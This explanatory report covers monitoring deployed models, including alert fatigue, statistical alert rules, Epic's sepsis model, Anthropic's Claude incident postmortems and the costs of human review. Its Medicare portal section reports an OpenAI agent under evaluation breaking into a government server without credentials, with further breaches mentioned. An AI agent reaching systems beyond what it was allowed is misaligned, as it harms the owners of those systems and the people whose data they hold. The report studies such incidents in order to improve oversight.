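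One engineer said that colleagues were "getting bombed with these alerts." Another usually ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. The burden fell mainly on the person on call, whose shift lasted one or two weeks. At one company, new staff panicked so often during their first shift that each rotation included a second person who followed along and asked questions.

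False alerts also caused harm when software acted on them automatically. If a data check rejects a record, the system needs another way to produce a prediction, usually an older or simpler model. Too many false rejections left teams with extra fallback models to maintain, and made the service worse when those models were less accurate than the main one.

None of the engineers said their company had found a setting that caught real problems without too many false alerts. One explained that the alert infrastructure was easy enough to build, but nobody knew what values to set. Hand-set bounds also went out of date, and the people who understood them left. The engineers worried less about slow natural drift than about sudden data corruption, because frequent retraining took care of the drift. Retraining may be enough to handle drift for them, but it needs fresh labels and won't repair a broken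 input.

These interviews predate most generative AI systems, but the 2025 survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues also found that practitioners had trouble setting thresholds and were fatigued by false alarms. The survey can't establish how common these problems are, because few respondents answered the question on challenges. The 40% whose answers fell under "operational overhead" also include people who complained about costs or learning new tools, as well as those who complained about alert fatigue.

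Leest and colleagues placed four of their seven focus groups at an early stage of monitoring, which they define partly as basic tracking "that teams rarely act upon." They don't say how much of this inaction comes from alert fatigue. A team may also ignore a chart because nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

### Alerts from the model itself

Doctors and nurses have a similar problem with alerts that a model sends about patients. These alerts go to the ward, while alerts about changes in the model's inputs go to whoever maintains the model. A model can send a ward too many alerts while working exactly as its developer intended, and a test for input drift would not detect the problem.

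The best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Epic is a US maker of electronic health records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than Epic's own figure. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (reported in the trade press by Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

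The number needed to evaluate measures the burden on staff as the number of flagged patients they must examine to find one true case. The study first reported 15, but a correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed it to 8. Together these figures imply that the model flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations, nearly one in five, to find about 900 cases.

Epic disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered the billing codes it used to define sepsis imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

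Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. The evaluations have improved too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, using scores the models produced in live use.

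| At a sensitivity of 60% | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better in every system, but most flags were still false. The number of false flags depends on how soon sepsis must follow for a flag to count as true. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. At the University of Michigan, staff would have to evaluate 8 scores above the threshold to find one followed by sepsis later in the stay. They would have to evaluate 35 to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 69 to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure suits a hospital that only puts flagged patients on a watchlist, while the other two are more relevant to a hospital that sends a nurse to the bedside for each flag.

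The threshold needed for a given sensitivity also differed between hospitals. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected if the threshold was too high, or overwhelm its staff with alerts if it was too low.

Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct stayed low. They did not measure whether staff ignored alerts or whether patients did better. Their results may also overstate the model's accuracy, because an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis.

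Many hospitals haven't moved to the better second version. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What the remedies cost

Every way of reducing false alerts also delays or suppresses some true ones. The simplest is the correction for multiple tests described earlier, which lowers the significance level from 1% to 0.005% for 200 features. Another is to keep the 1% level but send an alert only if the same feature fails its test on two days in a row. The table compares the two, assuming that a fault shifts one feature by a constant amount and that results on different days are independent.

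| Rule | False alerts a month | Fault caught on day 1 | Fault caught by day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level | 60 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.005% level | 0.3 | 42% | 67% |
| 1% level, two days running | 0.6 | 0% | 81% |

Both remedies remove about 99% of the false alerts. The correction catches fewer than half of the faults on the first day and needs about four days to catch nearly 90%. Waiting for a second day catches more faults by day 2, but it misses any fault that lasts only one day. It works less well in practice than in the table, because a holiday or a cold spell can distort the data for several days in a row.

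A less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alerts among all alerts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a higher limit than the last. This helps when a fault affects 20 features at once, but the procedure is nearly as strict as the simple correction when a fault affects only one.

#### Effect-size thresholds

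With enough records, a trivial but real difference can be statistically significant at any level, whatever correction the team applies. An effect-size threshold solves this problem by ruling out alerts about changes below a chosen size, as the tolerance τ did for falls in performance. The team might, for instance, require a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of at least 0.1.

This rule is unreliable with small samples. With only 100 records in each sample, the distance reaches 0.1 by chance about 70% of the time, so a team with small samples should also require statistical significance. The rule also misses serious faults in small groups. A broken data feed that affects only one region, with 3% of customers, can't change the overall distance by more than 0.03.

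Choosing the threshold is the hard part, though knowledge of the subject can help, as described earlier. A team with old labelled cases can also deliberately corrupt one feature, rerun the model and measure how much performance drops. If blanking out 2% of blood pressure values hardly affects which patients the model flags, but blanking out 20% makes it miss many more, the threshold should be somewhere between 2% and 20%. Some of the engineers in the 2022 interviews instead committed to a minimum level of performance, such as 95% accuracy. This bases the alert on the model's actual performance, but it works only where labels arrive in time.

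#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart is designed for small changes that last. Instead of judging each day separately, it adds up the deviations. Let z be the day's reading, measured in standard deviations above the baseline. The chart keeps a running sum

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alert when S exceeds about 4.8. A second sum does the same for falls. On an ordinary day the 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero. If every reading is one standard deviation too high, the sum grows by 0.5 a day and reaches the limit in about ten days. The table compares this chart with a fixed daily limit of three standard deviations, for readings that follow a bell curve and are independent from day to day.

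| Lasting change | Average wait, daily limit | Average wait, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alert) | 370 days | 370 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 days | 2 to 3 days |

At the same rate of false alerts, the chart detects the small change more than four times as fast and the large one at most about a day later. It seems to be the best of these remedies for slow declines, but it needs a fixed baseline. After a harmless but lasting change, such as a new clinic that brings in younger patients, it keeps raising alerts until somebody resets the baseline, and a careless reset can build a fault into the new baseline. The monitoring team also has to remove weekly patterns from the data first. Together, 200 such charts still produce a false alert about every other day.

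#### Grouped alerts

If one broken data feed disturbs nine features, a single alert is more useful than nine. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at LinkedIn that groups alerts this way. By then, the system had covered most of the company's live models for over a year.

AlerTiger computes daily statistics for each feature and for the model's scores. A neural network uses the previous 14 or 28 days to forecast each statistic and a band that should contain 95% of normal values. A second network, trained on labelled examples, estimates the probability that a value outside the band is a real anomaly. The system then keeps only anomalies that last at least two days, deviate by at least 1.3 times the width of the band (about five standard deviations on a bell curve), and occur in a model that handles at least 3% of its product's traffic. The model's owners get a single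 email with plots and the importance of each affected feature.

In one case, a change to LinkedIn's user interface altered the tracking data, and nine features of a model shifted. The model's owners received an alert, found the cause and retrained it.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on data from more than 1,000 models. The data included 18 periods in which the models' owners had recognised or fixed a real problem. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of the 18 problems that the system found.

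| | Precision | Recall | Implied true alerts | Implied false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 0.47 | 1.00 | 18 | 20 |
| Duration and severity filters | 0.49 | 1.00 | 18 | 19 |
| All filters | 0.50 | 0.94 | 17 | 17 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published rates. All the filters together removed about three false alerts and one alert for a real problem. AlerTiger missed that problem only when the traffic filter was on, so the problem probably concerned a model with little traffic. Prophet, a standard forecasting method, also found all 18 problems, with about three more false alerts than AlerTiger without filters. The counts are so small that these differences could easily be chance.

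A precision of about one half is far better than the 1.5% in the hospital example, and owners who find a real problem behind every second email have a reason to keep reading them. The perfect recall is less convincing, because the 18 problems are only those that the owners knew about, and a failure that nobody noticed would not have lowered it. AlerTiger is also unlikely to catch slow declines, because a change that takes a year hardly shows against a forecast based on the past four weeks. Xu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their forecasts adapted to anomalies too fast, so they now leave out the latest three days.

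Grouping alone doesn't make alerts more accurate. By default, AlerTiger sends an email if even one feature is abnormal. If the hospital grouped its alerts this way without making its tests stricter, it would get 26 messages a month instead of 60, and nearly all of them would still be false. Requiring at least five abnormal features would reduce false alerts to about 5% of days if the tests were independent, but the hospital would then miss every fault that affects only one feature, such as a laboratory's change of unit.

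#### Ranking by consequence

A team that can investigate only five alerts a week should choose the most important ones, for example by multiplying the probability that each alert is real by the harm if it is. An alert with a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would make the system miss 100 patients has an expected harm of 10 missed patients. It should come before an alert with a 50% chance of revealing a fault that would make the system miss two, though ranking by statistical significance might well reverse the order.

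The team has to estimate both numbers, and neither estimate will be good for faults the team hasn't seen before. LinkedIn's traffic filter is a crude ranking of this kind, and it probably led to the lost problem. Traffic is a reasonable guide to harm when each prediction matters about equally. It would be a poor guide in a hospital, where a model for a rare disease may handle few patients but make life-or-death decisions about them.

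One company in the 2022 interviews was building a model to rank its alerts by how often on-call engineers had acted on similar ones. This approach doesn't require people to estimate anything, but the model learns from their habits. If tired engineers have been ignoring a useful alert, the model will rank it lower, making it even less likely that anyone discovers the mistake.

A team can check for missed faults by investigating a small random sample of low-ranked or suppressed alerts each month. Suppose a hospital suppresses 55 of its 60 monthly alerts and checks 10 of the 55. If none of the 120 alerts it checks in a year is real, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.5% of suppressed alerts are real. That still allows for more than one missed fault a month, so the hospital could not conclude that the suppression is safe.

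## Slow response to problems already detected

An accurate alert doesn't reduce harm until someone acts on it. Ending the harm from a fault takes six steps: evidence arrives, someone reviews it, investigators find the cause, someone with authority decides what to do, engineers make the repair, and the team verifies that it worked. The faulty model usually stays in use throughout.

Delay can take three forms. In late detection, nobody knows about the fault yet. In late repair, the organisation knows about the fault but hasn't fixed it. In late notification, the organisation knows but hasn't told the people affected, who could protect themselves if they knew.

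### What each step costs

Suppose the hospital model's sensitivity falls overnight from 80% to 60%. If 500 patients deteriorate each month, the model now misses 100 more of them, or 3.3 a day. Outcomes take 30 days to arrive, and the next review is 15 days after that. The hospital then spends 14 days finding the cause and deciding what to do, and another 14 repairing the fault.

| Step | Length | Ends on day | Extra patients missed by then |
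|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive | 30 days | 30 | 100 |
| Next review | 15 days | 45 | 150 |
| Diagnosis and decision | 14 days | 59 | 197 |
| Repair | 14 days | 73 | 243 |

The hospital misses about 93 of the 243 patients after the review, when it already knows about the problem. It could have avoided these misses by returning to the previous version on the day of the review, if that version still had a sensitivity of 80%.

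The monitoring program could also have held the review sooner. By day 33, it had outcomes for about 50 patients who deteriorated after the fault began, and the model had flagged about 30 of them instead of the expected 40. If the model's performance had not changed, a result that bad would occur about once in a thousand times. Checking new outcomes daily would have revealed the problem 12 days before the review and benefited another 40 patients.

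The table leaves out verification of the repair. The first outcomes after the repair arrive on day 103, and a week's worth (about 117 deteriorating patients) by day 110. If the repair failed, the model will have missed another 123 patients by then. Running the repaired model on stored records from the weeks of the fault takes only hours, because the outcomes are already known. However, this tests only the model, so it may not reveal a fault in the live data feed.

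### Tracing the cause

Difficulty isolating the root cause of a problem was the most commonly reported challenge in a review by Naveed and colleagues, appearing in 31 of 94 sources. When sensitivity falls, the hospital has to consider whether the cause lies in the patients, the laboratory's equipment, the software that joins patient records, the model or the threshold for a flag. Several teams or companies may be responsible for these systems.

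In focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, problems with the data were the main kind of failure in six of the seven groups, but data engineers typically checked the data, not the team that ran the model. This division slows the response to problems. If the model team sees its predictions shift and has no measurements from earlier stages, it can't tell a serious failure from a harmless change. Data engineers who find an error but can't see the predictions don't know whether it matters.

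One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened" after false positives rose. Someone had changed a setting in the software that imports source data, and the effect had passed through several stages before it appeared. At the hospital's rate, a two-week investigation would mean 47 more missed patients. Another team took a few months to notice that a filter was wrongly excluding a quarter of its data.

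Some teams have a graph of how data flow from the original tables to the model. Pipeline software can draw this graph automatically. One team used its graph to find the filter that was shrinking its sample, and described the answer as obvious. But five of the seven groups had no such overview and traced faults by hand.

Teams could also mark every change to code, data or settings on the same chart as the metrics. One participant's team recorded its versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates" them with shifts in the data. These marks can suggest a cause but not prove it, because a change may precede an alert by chance. If a team makes ten changes a week at random times, there is about a 76% chance that at least one falls in the 24 hours before any given alert.

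Comparing subgroups can also help a team find the cause of a problem. In one incident, predictions shifted for every group of customers, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team suspected an internal fault, because an outside event such as a national holiday would more likely have affected only some groups. The cause was a failure in a system the model depended on.

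If performance fell just after the release of a new version, the hospital can roll back to the old version before looking for the cause.

### Why decisions stall

Often nobody is responsible for deciding how to respond to an alert. Participants in NIST's workshops described alerts without a response plan, and Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question. In a hospital, the data team may see that the model's sensitivity has fallen but have no authority to switch it off. The doctors have that authority but don't see the monitoring results, and the company that built the model can repair it but doesn't receive the outcomes. Each can reasonably wait for another to act. Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends on accurate detection, assigned responsibilities, a way to escalate problems and the ability to act.

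Without an agreed trigger, the people at the review also have to decide how large a fall is acceptable after one has already happened. Somebody will probably suggest waiting for another month of data to be cautious, but in this example the delay would lead to 100 missed patients.

People may dispute the evidence. By day 45 the hospital has outcomes for 250 deteriorating patients, and the model flagged 150 of them instead of the expected 200. Chance can't explain this, but a change in how clerks record deterioration might. Two doctors could check that in a day or two by reading 50 records. Other disputes are harder to settle with data. In two of the focus groups, people disagreed about what counts as correct. Data scientists wanted predictions to match how often the event really happens, while business staff wanted the system to trigger the number of actions they had planned for.

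Companies are most reluctant to fix a fault when it brings in money before it loses any. Suppose a lender's model starts to approve too many risky loans. Lending rises this month, but most of the defaults come next year. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's lending has a reason to ask for more evidence before acting, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

Finally, the team may have no safe earlier version to return to. They may not have kept one, or the old model may need an input that the hospital no longer records. The old model may also have the same problem. For example, if a laboratory has changed its units, the old model will receive the same wrong figures as the new one.

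Switching the model off can be worse than leaving the fault in place. At a sensitivity of 60%, the model still flags 300 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month. If nothing replaced those flags, 28 days without the model would leave another 280 deteriorating patients unflagged. If nurses using a paper checklist could identify 70%, they would find 50 more patients a month than the faulty model does. The hospital therefore has to compare the fallback with the model as it currently performs, which requires measuring the fallback in advance.

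### Three faults in Claude, 2025

Anthropic's language model Claude gave some users worse answers for about six weeks in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to one version, Claude Sonnet 4, start going to the wrong servers (0.8% at first) |
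| Early August | Users begin to report worse answers |
| 25–26 August | New deployments introduce the other two faults |
| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 29 August | A routine change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spike |
| 31 August | Misrouting reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the second fault, which put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers |
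| 4 September | It deploys a fix for the misrouting and rolls back the third fault in one model, Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | It rolls back the third fault in another model, Opus 3 |
| 16–18 September | The misrouting fix finishes reaching all platforms |

The misrouting lasted 30 days before the first fix, mostly because Anthropic detected it late. Anthropic noticed the early complaints but couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small share of bad answers also has little effect on an average. If misrouting made an answer 30 percentage points more likely to fail (an invented figure), the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.24 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 4.8 points at the peak.

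Many more people noticed than the 0.8% suggests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of worse answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The three faults were slow to diagnose because they overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. Anthropic plans to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening those rules.

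A repair exposed the third fault. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic has since replaced it with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient.

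Anthropic first told users that the problems were over before it had fully verified this. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice of 9 September that describes two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic found that one of them also affected Opus 3, and the misrouting fix was still being rolled out to some servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows more care the second time. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had deployed fixes for every fault, then monitored the results for five days before closing the incident.

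### Three more in Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic's later account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three more problems, which occurred in March and April 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

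In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic eventually restored the old one. Anthropic knew what it had changed and roughly what users disliked about it, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do.

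Diagnosis took longer in the second case, where Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Code reviews and several kinds of automated tests had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

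The third problem lasted only four days. Weeks of testing before release had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction responsible in its next release.

Anthropic wrote both accounts itself, and neither gives how much worse the answers were overall or how many people the faults harmed. They contain dates and technical detail that few organisations publish. In both years, users noticed a decline before the company's evaluations detected one, and Anthropic credits the users' reports with helping it find the causes.

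### The Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was a language model that could operate tools, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that, without an account or password, it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

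The agent had not been deployed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes an unreleased model under evaluation, and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) refers to internal training and evaluation. The case is therefore not strictly a failure of post-deployment monitoring at OpenAI, but the agent was acting on a live government website, and the delays that followed could occur just as easily with a deployed system.

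| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
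| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public | 97 |

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal took up to 54 days to detect. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face in July. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

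Notification then took at least another 29 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he accepted this was "not good enough". The notification email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, at a public address for reporting security problems.

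Part of the remaining delay was on the Australian side. Staff were supposed to check that inbox daily, but they found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, on a Friday afternoon, and started validating it on Monday. By then they were also working to secure the portal. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The late notification delayed the repair, because only Services Australia could fix its portal. OpenAI knew about the weakness for at least 29 days before Services Australia did, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent did read parts of internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server.

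Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI also monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that detects unintended internet activity. KBC reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous 83 days, but the second hack shows that the new precautions had not stopped such breaches. OpenAI is also checking its earlier tests back to November 2025 and may find more breaches.

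### What a response plan contains

A working plan settles as much as possible before anything goes wrong. It names one person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, and lets either of them restrict the model or withdraw it without needing consent from whoever profits from it. If another company runs the model, the contract should at least allow the hospital to hide the model's flags.

The plan also states a trigger and the default response. For instance, if sensitivity falls below 75% over at least 100 deteriorating patients, the owner might have 24 hours to restore the previous version or record a reason for keeping the current one. False alarms can still occur occasionally with a sample of 100, so the owner should remain free to decline the rollback.

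The default action depends on the fault and on what is available. Restricting the model is useful when the fault affects only some cases. For example, if a model fails only on records from one laboratory, the hospital can hide the scores for those records and keep the rest.

To be able to roll back, the team has to keep the old model along with its data preparation and threshold. It should also rehearse the switch, which may show that the old version no longer runs while there is still time to fix it. Shutdowns should be rehearsed too, because staff who haven't used the paper checklist for two years will need practice.

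The response plan needs a separate list of contacts and time limits for notification. A general inbox is a poor place to report a serious breach, so the plan should name a person at each affected organisation and require a reply. If that person doesn't reply within a day, someone should telephone. The first message can be short, stating what the sender knows, what the sender doesn't yet know and when the next message will come. The plan must also meet any legal deadline for reporting.

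Finally, the plan defines when the incident is over. The hospital might require a successful test on stored records and then a week of new outcomes at the expected sensitivity. It should also look for the same fault in its other models, as Anthropic had to do with Opus 3.

The hospital could stop the harm on day 34 if it checked outcomes daily, made a decision within a day and had a tested earlier version of the model. The model would then miss about 113 extra patients instead of 243. It would miss nearly all of those 113 in the 30 days before any outcomes arrive, so further planning would prevent few of these misses. To prevent more, the hospital would need to get outcomes sooner or get an earlier warning from another signal.

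Support for these measures comes mostly from incidents and reasoning like this. Naveed and colleagues list better corrective responses as a direction for future work, so a hospital should treat its first plan as a draft and revise it after each rehearsal.

### When acting fast does harm

A rollback in response to a false alarm can make things worse. Suppose the previous version has a sensitivity of 76%, compared with the current version's 80%. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the hospital will miss 80 fewer patients a month by rolling back. If it hasn't fallen, the hospital will miss 20 more. The expected benefit and harm are equal when the probability of a real fault is 20%, because 0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20.

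The evidence at the day-45 review is far above that level, so the hospital should roll back at once. But only about 1.5% of the alerts from the previous section's nightly tests of 200 input features were true. If software rolled the model back after each of those alerts, the hospital would miss about 19 more patients on average for every month it spent on the old version, even if every real fault cut sensitivity to 60%. Automatic rollback makes sense only for alerts that are right often enough, and a team can identify these by keeping a record of past alerts.

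One team in the focus groups run by Leest and colleagues reduces false alarms by treating a shift as important only when several measures change together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the pattern of predictions. This should make it safer to act quickly, but the method will miss faults that affect only one measure.

A team that retrains quickly often finds that a passing event has distorted its training data. The retrained model adapts to the event, and its performance falls when the event ends. Waiting a few weeks would show whether the change in the data was going to last. If the model is doing serious harm, the team can restrict it or roll it back in the meantime.

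Rollbacks can also restore older faults. When Anthropic returned Claude Code to more reasoning by default, it brought back the conditions that had made the program seem to freeze. An old version may lack a security fix or a correction for one group of patients, and everyone may have forgotten why the team replaced it. A list of known faults for each stored version would let the owner check for them before switching. Even a justified rollback may need care, as GPT-4o's did.

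Notifying people early carries less risk, because the sender can correct a mistaken message. The recipient still has to investigate, and publicly announcing a security hole could help attackers before anyone has closed it. This is a good reason to tell the affected organisation privately first, but it doesn't justify withholding the warning altogether.

Releasing changes gradually reduces the need for hurried decisions, and after the 2026 faults Anthropic said it would do this for any change that might make Claude less capable. Suppose the hospital gives a new version to a random 10% of its patients, and the version has a sensitivity of 60%. It takes a month for 50 of these patients to deteriorate and another month for the last of their outcomes to arrive, by which time the model has missed about 20 extra patients. If everyone had received the new version at once, the hospital would have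 had the same evidence on day 33, but the model would have missed 110 extra patients. However, if the new version is better, most patients wait two months for it. Gradual release also doesn't protect against faults that come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory's change of units, which affects all patients on the same day.

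## Too little money, staff and access

The hospital needs staff to confirm outcomes, investigate alerts, compare groups of patients and rehearse rollbacks. Many organisations don't have enough staff for this. Others have the staff but lack information that only the model's developer, or only its deployer, can see.

### What monitoring consumes

Expert time is often the largest cost. At Stanford, an audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to a KFF Health News report in Scientific American. One person working full time could do that in about three weeks, so the auditors probably spent much of the eight to ten months waiting for data or for busy colleagues.

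*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes what is probably the same 115-hour audit, and its results show what a hospital would miss by skipping the work. The auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set period, and used the answers in place of outcomes. Among patients in general hospital care, a model from Epic flagged 20% of the cases that clinicians identified. A model built at Stanford flagged 69%, though it also flagged more than three times as many patients overall. Both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose records listed their race as "Other".

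The table gives a rough yearly budget for monitoring the hospital's model. The 60 alerts a month come from the earlier example of nightly tests, the audit time is half of Stanford's 115 hours, and the other figures are invented.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Investigating 60 alerts a month, 30 minutes each | 360 |
| Confirming outcomes in 100 records a month, 15 minutes each | 300 |
| Maintaining the monitoring software, 2 hours a week | 104 |
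| Monthly review, five people for an hour | 60 |
| Yearly audit | 58 |
| Total | 882 |

These 882 hours are about half of a full-time job, or €88,000 at €100 an hour. But hospitals rarely have only one model. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 81% used AI, and those with at least one of the 16 listed uses had about nine on average (Richwine, Everson and Nong, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). If each use needed 882 hours, nine would require nearly five full-time staff.

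Computing usually costs less than staff. If an AI agent produces 5 megabytes of logs per task and does a million tasks a month, a year of logs takes up 60 terabytes. At €20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs about €1,200 a month, the price of 12 hours of expert time. Services that index logs for searching charge much more, which may be why some practitioners in the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues complained about the cost of storing and analysing monitoring data. AI agents may also raise computing costs. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers will have to accept a "monitorability tax" by running slightly weaker models, or more expensive ones, to keep agents' behaviour open to inspection.

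Organisations often leave out the cost of monitoring when they decide whether to buy a model. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found few formal economic evaluations of AI in health care, and noted that the usual evaluation methods often omit the cost of retraining and monitoring. If a tool saves nurses 1,200 hours a year but takes 882 hours to monitor, the net saving is 318 hours. An evaluation that left out monitoring would overstate the saving almost fourfold. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals budget for validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the vendor's bill.

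If the hospital has one full-time employee, who works 1,700 hours a year, to monitor nine models, each model gets about 189 hours a year. Outcome checks and audits are the easiest tasks to cut, because nothing visibly breaks when they stop. Without them, the hospital can still chart the models' inputs, but it can't detect a change like the new treatment protocol described earlier, which didn't change any of the inputs.

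### The arithmetic of human review

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of one in a thousand is too high. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a month, and a reviewer reads 100 chosen at random and finds no dangerous advice. Even if one conversation in a thousand contained dangerous advice, a sample of that size would include none of them about 90% of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

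p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table assumes 15 minutes per review.

| Reviews, no failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25 |
| 300 | 1% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 |

If reviewers check 100 of a system's one million monthly conversations and find none dangerous, as many as 30,000 (3%) could still be dangerous. Lowering that upper limit to 1,000 (0.1%) takes 750 hours of review, which costs €75,000 at €100 an hour.

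Even 3,000 reviews may not be enough. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 reviews contain no failures. One failure raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the company would need roughly 1,700 more reviews without a failure to bring it back to 0.1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company will probably have to review many more than 3,000 conversations, unless its chatbot's true failure rate is far lower than 0.1%.

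Reviewers also miss some dangerous answers. If they notice only 80% of them, the company needs about 3,750 reviews that find nothing dangerous, which would take 940 hours. Having two people read every conversation would raise the share they notice to 96%, if they make mistakes independently, but would take 1,560 hours. Reading more conversations once takes less time, although the company would still need some double reviews to learn how many dangerous answers its reviewers miss.

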